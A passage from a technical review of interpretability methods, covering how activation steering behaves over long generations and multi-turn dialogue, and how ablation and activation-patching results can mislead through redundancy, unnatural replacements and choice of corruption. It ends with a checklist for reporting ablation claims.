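With $\phi = 0.9$, a single injection shifts the next token by $g$, and about 35% of that shift remains ten tokens later. Steering every token makes the shift grow toward a limit of $g/(1-\phi) = 10g$. Eshraghi and colleagues assume this recurrence to prove that their method is stable, so it illustrates how steering could accumulate but is not evidence that it does. Among methods that steered the same share of tokens in their experiments, the ones that changed behavior most chose the tokens furthest from the desired direction or steered more after a run of such tokens.

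Long conversations provide more direct evidence of harm. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang et al., 2026) identifies the cache as a cause. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of the paper, the cache stores steered states that later steps reuse, and this "KV-cache contamination" makes multi-turn dialogue less coherent. Kang and colleagues propose intervening on attention instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

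*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the decline over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B and a cache that persisted between turns. With contrastive activation addition, a standard method that adds the average difference in activations between two sets of examples, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, and the model got stuck in repetition loops. With an instruction in the system prompt instead of steering, the share fell from 91% to 71%, so some of the decline is not specific to steering.

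Repetitive text encourages more repetition, much as a model's own errors can lead to further errors through self-conditioning, so these loops do not prove that the cache is responsible. Isolating the cache's contamination would require keeping the conversation's text and recomputing its cache without the vector before the next reply.

Steering at every token sometimes has better results. *DIAL* (2026) uses a trained steering method and scores how strongly each reply expresses a concept. With steering at every token, the score fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. With a single instruction at the start, it fell from 0.64 to 0.20 over the same turns, close to the unsteered score of 0.16. Here, the effect of continued steering weakened but lasted longer than that of the instruction.

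The size of the perturbation also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of making Llama-3.3-70B less dismissive. With the method that displaced the activations most, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. It stayed stable with one of the other two. In a parallel test on dishonesty, repetition stayed below 5% with all three methods.

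### The apparent reset after a late injection

Sun and colleagues also steered the residual stream at layer 24 or 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and concluded that the next forward pass cancels the injection almost exactly. At each token, they measured the state along ten directions that distinguish characters and pushed it toward the average state for the anxious programmer. If $h_t^{\text{pre}}$ and $h_t^{\text{post}}$ are the states just before and after the push, their reset ratio is

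$$R_t = \frac{\|h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{post}}\|}{\|h_t^{\text{post}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}\|}.$$

With strong pushes, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the change from one token to the next pointed almost directly away from the programmer. Sun and colleagues call this pattern "reset dynamics" and attribute it to a restoring force in the model.

But the ratio would be close to 1 even without any such force, because the numerator compares two different tokens. The next token starts from its own embedding, so its residual stream doesn't contain the injected vector. The cache can't carry the vector into the next token's state at layer 28 either, because an injection at layer 28 changes only the keys and values of later layers. The injection can affect that state only by changing which token the model emits.

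If the injection has no effect at all on the next token, the numerator is the length of the ordinary change between the two tokens minus the injected vector. For an injection of length $F$ and an ordinary change of length $n$ perpendicular to it,

$$R = \sqrt{1 + \frac{n^2}{F^2}}.$$

The weakest push gives an estimate of $n$. It had a length of 4.0 and a ratio of 1.64, which implies an ordinary change of about 5.2. Using that value for the stronger pushes gives the last column:

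| Layer | Length of push | Measured ratio | Ratio expected without any resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4.0 | 1.64 | 1.64 (used for the estimate) |
| 28 | 17.8 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 21.8 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 28 | 35.5 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The measured ratios are slightly lower than this calculation predicts, so the next state ended up a little nearer the programmer than expected. A force that pushed the state back beyond its ordinary position would have raised the ratio instead. The architecture therefore accounts for essentially the whole reset. The ratio also stayed near 1 when the researchers prevented the model from attending to any of its earlier output, as expected if the reset needs no response from the network.

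A push can change the output even when the state resets at the next token. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues added a fixed vector at layer 28 at every step. At strength 2, the model wrote fluent text in the target character's style, and at strength 4 it kept repeating "totally". This happened for all three target characters, with one reply for each setting. The push altered the output through the last few layers, even though the next token's state at layer 28 did not start from the pushed position.

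To test for active resistance, one would have to follow the vector through the later layers at the steered token and check whether those layers add something that opposes it.

### Recovery while steering continues

Some models return to the original task while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations and used sparse autoencoder latents to steer every generated token toward an unrelated topic. They set the strength for each latent so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

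In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

Of 4,877 steered replies from the 70-billion-parameter model, 7.4% contained an explicit restart. About half of these restarts improved the answer, which gives a recovery rate of 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three Gemma 2 models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles instead of latents gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

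The difference between models is not clear evidence that size matters. The researchers steered the largest model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%. They chose the earlier point because it produced clearer recoveries, but it also leaves more layers to respond to the injection. The 3.8% rate covers only explicit restarts, so it excludes cases where a model drifted back to the topic without saying so.

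A model could restart because it reads its own off-topic text, without any sensitivity to the steering. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same source prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones.

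Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the correction less likely to succeed. The exact difference in restart rates is less certain, because the test used only long off-topic replies and so excluded prompts where the steered model had corrected itself early.

A second control examined what happens after the restart. Text that is back on topic should itself help the model stay there. For 447 recovery episodes, the researchers compared the text after the correction with two other steered continuations:

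| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| After on-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for nearly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than other relevant text, or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates.

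Selection could also contribute. If episodes were included only when they met the paper's definition of recovery, their second attempts had already scored higher than their first. The other two conditions used new continuations that did not have to pass this test. Generating several new continuations from each original correction sentence would make the comparison fairer.

The researchers also looked for internal causes. They paired the model's answers with the right prompts and with the wrong ones, and found 26 latents whose activity differed. Zeroing all 26 during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while first attempts scored about the same. When they instead zeroed random latents with similar activity, the recovery rate was 4.2%, slightly above the original 3.8%. On 20 new prompts, where the recovery rate was 5.0%, zeroing the chosen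 latents cut it by 30–45%.

These latents contribute to recovery, but most recoveries don't depend on them. About half were more active on relevant text, and removing either half reduced recovery, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text. Because the researchers chose the latents by comparing relevant and irrelevant answers, the ablation is compatible with a model that responds only to its own text, and does not show that the model can detect the injected vector.

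Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Choosing the layer, strength and duration

The middle layers are a reasonable first place to try an injection. A late injection has few layers left through which to affect later tokens. An early one passes through more layers that can change its direction, as happened to the concept vectors that faded with depth in Llama-3.1-8B. The two cache experiments also support using the middle layers, but they cover few models. Zhu and Zhu tested nine depths for each model and task, which is safer than reusing a layer choice from another model.

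Steering strength should be set relative to the norm of the residual stream, which usually grows with depth. The useful range can be narrow. McKenzie and colleagues found the most recoveries slightly below the strength that lowered first-attempt scores to 30, and stronger steering led to repetition. A weaker vector may also keep most of the benefit with less loss of accuracy. When Vitenko tested VERS on 400 math problems, full strength reduced token use by 32.2% and accuracy by 3.1 points, while half strength reduced them by 29.8% and 1.6 points.

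How long to steer depends on when the behavior occurs, and neither refusal nor self-checking requires a vector at every token. The first words of a response largely settle whether the model refuses, so brief steering at the start suits refusal. The model can start checking its work at any paragraph, so VERS steers at every paragraph break.

The steering strength has to be reset whenever the steered positions change. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama when steering only the last prompt token, but 3 for both when steering every token. The maximums were also 50 and 80 when steering every generated token but none of the prompt, so the number of generated tokens steered does not by itself explain the drop to 3. Steering the whole prompt but none of the output lowered the maximum to 5.

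### Vectors that were weak from the start

Steering can fail even if later layers don't counteract it, because the vector may not represent the intended behavior well. If the vector is the average difference in activations between two groups of examples, and activations vary widely within each group, the vector may point partly toward unrelated features.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure the separation between the groups with a signal-to-noise ratio:

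$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The denominator sums the variances of all activation entries within each of the two groups. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a total variance of 4, the ratio is $4/8 = 0.5$. If each group has a total variance of 16, the ratio falls to 0.125.

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength. In artificial data with a known feature direction, a higher ratio also went with a vector closer to that direction. The tests on real models used multiple-choice questions, and the correlation does not prove that better separation causes better steering. Researchers can still check the ratio before attributing a weak effect to later layers.

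A clearly separated vector can still represent the wrong thing. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026), a vector stores what a user said in one conversation and steers the model in another. Subtracting the activations for a jazz fan's statement from those for "I can't stand jazz music" gave a vector that steered recommendations away from jazz. Subtracting the average for similar statements about other kinds of music instead gave a vector that steered them toward jazz, because this removed most of the dislike and left the topic.

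Some information does not fit into a fixed vector. When Jumle stored facts such as the name of a user's dog in such a vector, at most 15% of replies used the fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At higher strength, the model repeated the name instead of answering. Attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt when a question calls for it, but a fixed vector pushes the model toward the same word at every token.

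## What patching and ablation experiments can show

Ablation and patching experiments are meant to show something about the undisturbed model, whereas a steering vector only has to change what the model does. Interpreting these experiments therefore depends on whether later layers compensate for the change, amplify it or respond in ways they never would on ordinary text.

Researchers use these experiments to argue that a component is necessary for a behavior, sufficient for it, or responsible for a certain share of it. In the table, a clean run uses a prompt that produces the behavior, and a corrupted run uses an altered prompt that does not.

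| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The component is necessary | Corrupt or remove it in a clean run | The behavior breaks |
| The component is sufficient to restore the behavior | Copy its clean activation into a corrupted run | The behavior returns |
| A group of components is sufficient by itself | Ablate everything outside the group | The behavior survives |
| The component supplies a given share | Measure its direct effect, its total effect or both | The share stays similar whatever state the other components are in |

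As with the landmark prompts, a patching result covers only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't find the components that make the answer a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without having produced it alone. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output in a corrupted run brings the answer back, because that output already includes the head's contribution and carries everything the later layers need. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing.

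### Two heads and 3 logits

Suppose that either of two heads can supply the 3 logits by which the right answer leads. Let $a$ be 1 when the first head carries its clean signal and 0 when it doesn't, and let $b$ be the same for the second. The lead is then

$$y = 3\,(a + b - ab).$$

Removing one head costs nothing and removing both costs 3. If the answer needs both heads, the lead is $3ab$ instead, and if each head adds half, it is $1.5(a+b)$. Corrupting and restoring give different pictures of the three cases:

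| How the heads combine | Corrupt one head in a clean run | Corrupt both | Restore one head in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | Lose 0 | Lose 3 | Gain 3 |
| Both are needed (AND) | Lose 3 | Lose 3 | Gain 0 |
| Each adds half | Lose 1.5 | Lose 3 | Gain 1.5 |

Corrupting one head at a time misses both heads in the OR pair, while restoring one at a time finds both. For the AND pair, corrupting finds both heads and restoring finds neither. The table also shows why it is risky to claim that a head contributes a certain share of the effect. For the OR pair, corrupting each head in turn assigns the two heads a total of 0 of the 3 logits, while restoring each in turn assigns them 6. Averaging the two methods gives every head 1.5 logits in all three cases. Those shares add up to 3, but they don't show whether the model could do without one of the heads.

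Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but this works only if both heads are active in the clean run. Suppose the second head writes nothing while the first one works, and supplies 3 logits only when the first one's signal is missing. Corrupting either head still causes no loss, but restoring the second head in a corrupted run now gains nothing either, because its saved activation comes from a run in which it wrote nothing. To find the second head by restoring it, a researcher would have to use its activation from a clean run with the first head ablated. The backups in GPT-2 small lie between these two cases, since they already supported the right name somewhat before any ablation.

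Compensation is often incomplete, so a component's effect can still be noticeable. But in the three smaller Pythia models, the name-retrieving heads would have seemed not to matter if judged by total effect alone.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They studied circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a behavior, and edges, the connections from one component to a later one. They classed an edge as OR if they found it only by restoring, as AND if they found it only by corrupting, and as additive if they found it both ways. They then removed one or two edges of the same class that led into the same component.

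Removing a single OR edge had little effect, partly because OR edges are by definition the ones that corrupting misses. Comparing the removal of one edge with the removal of two is more informative. Removing a second AND edge added little damage, while removing a second additive edge added a lot. The OR edges into a component almost all came from heads with the same function, as expected of redundant parts, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

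The smallest circuit that reproduces a behavior needs only one edge from each OR gate, so a search for it discards the others even though they work. Which edge the search keeps can depend on its order or its random starting point. When Chen and colleagues combined corrupting with restoring, the circuits they found reproduced the behavior about as well as before. Removing those circuits did more damage than removing circuits of equal size found by corrupting alone.

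### When an ablation does too much

An ablation can also overstate a component's importance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt, from spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement itself. The replacement may carry false information or be inconsistent with the network's other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

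Suppose a model chooses between two answers with 99% confidence, and one component carries all the information it uses to choose. If that component's output is replaced with an uninformative one, the model should fall back to 50% for each answer, which gives a KL divergence of 0.64. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the opposite answer, the model becomes 99% confident in the wrong answer, and the divergence is 4.5, about seven times as large, even though both replacements remove the same information.

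Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_a(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component held at $a$. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, and the average damage from resampling is an average over many constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. In practice, the search for the best constant starts from the mean and uses gradient descent.

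The comparison of methods covered all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, ablated one at a time on the name-completion task. The matched prompts in the table differ only in the names they contain.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL) | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average output | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
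| Output on a random prompt from the task | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero ablation did about 17 times as much damage on average as the optimal constant, and it ranked the components quite differently from matched prompts. For a typical component, matched prompts and the optimal constant do nearly the same damage, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so a small number of components must account for most of the gap.

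The constant used in optimal ablation can reproduce anything that a component does identically on every prompt. If a head always signals that a name comes next, the constant can preserve that signal, and the head will look unimportant even though the model depends on it. Zero ablation would remove the signal. Part of the gap between the methods therefore comes from a difference in what they measure, although Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond the optimal level to spoofing. Optimal ablation measures how much the model depends on information that varies between the task's prompts, and it can still miss a component's role when other components supply the same information.

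The choice of replacement also changes how whole circuits compare. When Li and Janson used optimal constants for everything outside the circuit, the best circuit they found had 29% less error than the hand-built name-completion circuit of the same size. With the other methods, smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one. They take the smaller gap as support for optimal ablation, because researchers built the name-completion circuit from a careful study of the model. This argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is nearly right. The optimized constants may also themselves help a small circuit perform well.

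### Corrupted prompts and measures

The way a researcher corrupts a prompt can affect the results just as much. An early study of factual recall added strong random noise to the token vectors of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored activations to see which ones brought back the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts and compared noise with swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". With noise, the effect of restoring groups of MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was not prominent, and the highest value was two to five times lower, depending on the group size.

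On the name-completion task, adding noise and swapping tokens led to different lists of important heads. Noise made one early head appear to hurt performance. On ordinary prompts this head helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice, but its attention pattern largely disappeared when noise changed its input vectors. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the network into unusual internal states. Noise does not always give the sharper peak, since swapping tokens did so on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

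They recommend swapping tokens, so that the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text, and measuring the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Heimersheim and Nanda give similar advice. Probabilities distort the comparison because the same change in logits can change them by very different amounts. With two candidate answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 adds 46 percentage points to the right answer's probability, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 1.6.

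A logit difference can also be misleading. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can shrink the gap and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

### Recent tests of circuit claims

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further to concentrate a behavior in a smaller circuit. It evaluates each circuit by replacing the activations outside it with activations from corrupted prompts. When average activations were used instead, circuits for completing code documentation had zero accuracy in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. A report that such a circuit works is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the replacement used.

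The same paper shows that edges in a circuit can be redundant. On name completion, removing every edge of the concentrated circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after removing equally many random edges. Yet only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when removed one at a time. In circuits from the original models, the figure was 0%, so every edge would have seemed unnecessary if tested alone.

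Some ablation results hold regardless of what replaces the ablated activations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns to add an extra 1 from prompts whose example sums are all one too high. Ablating a set of heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every test problem, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values specific to each problem. This result is also easier to interpret than a general loss of accuracy, because the model could still add.

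Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They studied six tasks, including arithmetic, name completion and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. To allow for the damage that any large ablation does, they measured necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after a random ablation} - \text{accuracy after ablating the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}},$$

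where the random ablation removes the same number of heads and MLPs from outside the circuit. By this measure, the circuits mattered for most tasks. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit of another task. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which many tasks need.

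The two search methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with 23% of their combined components in common. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common. The overall conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation, so the choice between them did not cause the problem.

A random control is an easy test for a circuit to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. Comparing a circuit with circuits for other tasks is a stricter test. Comparisons between stages of training also need care. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) points out that the choice of ablation can change whether two versions of a model appear to share a circuit.

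### The right answer by the wrong route

Unnatural activations usually harm a model, but they can also make an experiment succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions produce activations outside a model's normal range. The difference may have no effect on later layers, or it may activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs.

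To learn how to recognize such cases, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts, but an unusual activation can switch them on. Repeating an intervention with the pathways turned off showed whether its success had depended on them.

The distance between a patched activation and natural ones did not reliably show whether a patch had succeeded through a genuine pathway or a planted one. On a pronoun task, Liu and Chen scored two common distance measures by how often they ranked a success through a planted pathway as more unusual than a genuine one. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5, so successes through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations. A better test restricted later neurons to their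 range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. It scored 0.82 or higher when individual neurons had left their normal range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within it and only their combination was unusual.

In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The main risk comes from methods that optimize an intervention. Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the model's answer in models with planted pathways that push neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes came mostly through those pathways. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a subject–verb task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions from the search.

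These results give some support to the argument in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that mean ablation is acceptable because unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. The researchers also checked that ablating the parts they considered relevant destroyed performance. The argument is weaker for optimized replacements such as optimal ablation, which Liu and Chen did not test.

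### What freezing answers

Freezing later components at their clean-run outputs isolates the direct effect, while letting them respond gives the total effect. With the silent backup, removing the first head reduces the output by 3 logits if the researcher freezes the backup and by 0 if the backup can respond.

Freezing does not reveal every kind of redundancy. In the OR pair, the second head is already active, so removing the first head leaves the answer unchanged even when the second is frozen. By the formula for $y$, the first head's effect is $3(1-b)$, which is 3 when the second head's signal is absent ($b=0$) and 0 when it is present ($b=1$). Freezing only fixes the value of $b$ at which the researcher measures this effect.

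In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem. They show that the effect patching attributes to a component includes interactions, which measure how much that effect depends on the state of other components. In the example, the interaction is the term $-3ab$. Interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations and are negligible where the model responds almost linearly. The researchers also argue that each obvious way of removing interactions fails in predictable ways, so simply subtracting them does not give the component's true importance.

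Freezing later components also hides any effect that passes through them. For example, the heads that detect a repeated name influence the answer by changing what later heads attend to. If every later head were frozen, the detecting heads would have no measured effect, although the task depends on them. Path patching avoids this by letting a change reach only one chosen later component, but it takes many more experiments. Freezing can also create unnatural states, because a frozen component keeps the output it computed from a signal that is no longer there.

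Experiments that freeze components can therefore support claims about how the intact model reached its answer, but they can't be used to predict what happens when someone deletes a head, because the outputs of later components will also change.

### Other remedies and their costs

Ablating components jointly finds both active duplicates and silent backups, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Restoring heads one at a time can shorten the list of candidates, though it misses silent backups. A joint ablation is also a larger disturbance, so it needs to be compared with ablations of random groups of the same size. The larger disturbance could in principle explain part of the extra damage from ablating the name movers together with their backups.

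Weakening a component in steps, as in the dose experiments on true-or-false statements, gives more detail than a single ablation, but each step requires another run.

Using activations from matched prompts keeps the disturbance close to the model's natural variation. However, the two prompts must line up almost token by token, and Li and Janson note that some tasks have no suitable pairs. Activations from a matched prompt may also retain useful information about the original. For other replacements, a researcher can compare the size of the change with how much activations usually differ between two prompts, although Liu and Chen's results show that a small distance is not a reliable test on its own.

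Repeating the experiment on many prompts shows how general a result is, but averages can describe a circuit that no single prompt uses. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components for each example as its circuit. With the first of their search methods, components that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit, while those that appeared in every example made up only 38.5% on average. For individual MLP neurons, those that appeared in at least half of the examples made up just 3.9%.

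Picking the components with the largest effects also picks up chance results, so the chosen components need to be tested on new prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead repeats its whole selection procedure under the assumption that the labels within each pair of prompts are interchangeable. If the real result is no larger than the results of these repetitions, it could be an artifact of the search. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't establish that the chosen heads are the only ones or the smallest possible set.

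### From one token to a whole text

Most of these experiments score a single next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) partly tests whether such scores predict what happens over a longer text. In ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, it removes the predicted token's output direction from the residual stream and divides the rest into three parts. The first contains the few directions along which prompts differ most, the second the next few, and the third the thousands that remain.

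Rotating either the first or the second part once, at an early layer, had a similarly small effect on the next-token prediction, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.05. Later layers seemed to undo much of the change. The first part began about 102 degrees from its original orientation and ended within 2 degrees of it in the seven models without experts. However, new output from later layers could reduce this angle without canceling the disturbance.

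When Guda repeated the rotations at every generated token, the two parts behaved very differently:

| Repeated rotation | First changed token, on average | Texts that changed at the first token | Texts that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| Second part | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |

The similar one-pass scores therefore did not predict these results. But the repeated rotations were also applied at about 70% of the network's depth instead of 12.5%, and on open-ended prompts instead of short questions. Repetition, depth or prompt type could each explain why the two parts gave different results. Comparing a single rotation with rotation at every token, using the same directions, layer and prompts, would isolate the effect of repetition.

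In another comparison, the one-pass score correctly ranked two interventions by how many generated texts they changed. Halving the length of the remainder gave a KL divergence of 0.047, while scrambling its direction gave 2.846. During generation, halving left 38.8% of the texts unchanged and scrambling left 6.1%. The one-pass measurements again used the short questions, while the generated texts came from a more varied set of prompts.

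The intervention changed 61% of texts, even though the divergence was only 0.047. Just 12.4% of texts changed at the first token, but a 1.3% chance of a change at each of the remaining 63 tokens would be enough to explain the rest. Most of the changed texts were slightly different versions of the original response, and 1.5% of all texts broke down. A small effect on one token can therefore mean that the text will probably change, but it doesn't mean that the model will do worse.

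### What a credible ablation claim should report

- The component, the token positions and the prompts, including exactly how the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones.
- The replacement activation, with results for at least one alternative.
- Whether the experiment corrupts a clean run or restores a corrupted one.
- Which later components could respond, with direct and total effects listed separately.
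- The change in each relevant logit and how much it varies between prompts.
- The effect of ablating random components of the same number and type, and of ablating another task's circuit.
- For a claim that a component is unimportant, the result of ablating it together with likely backups.
- How many components the researcher searched, and the result on new prompts.
- Whether the effect concerns one token or a whole text, and whether the intervention acts once or at every step.
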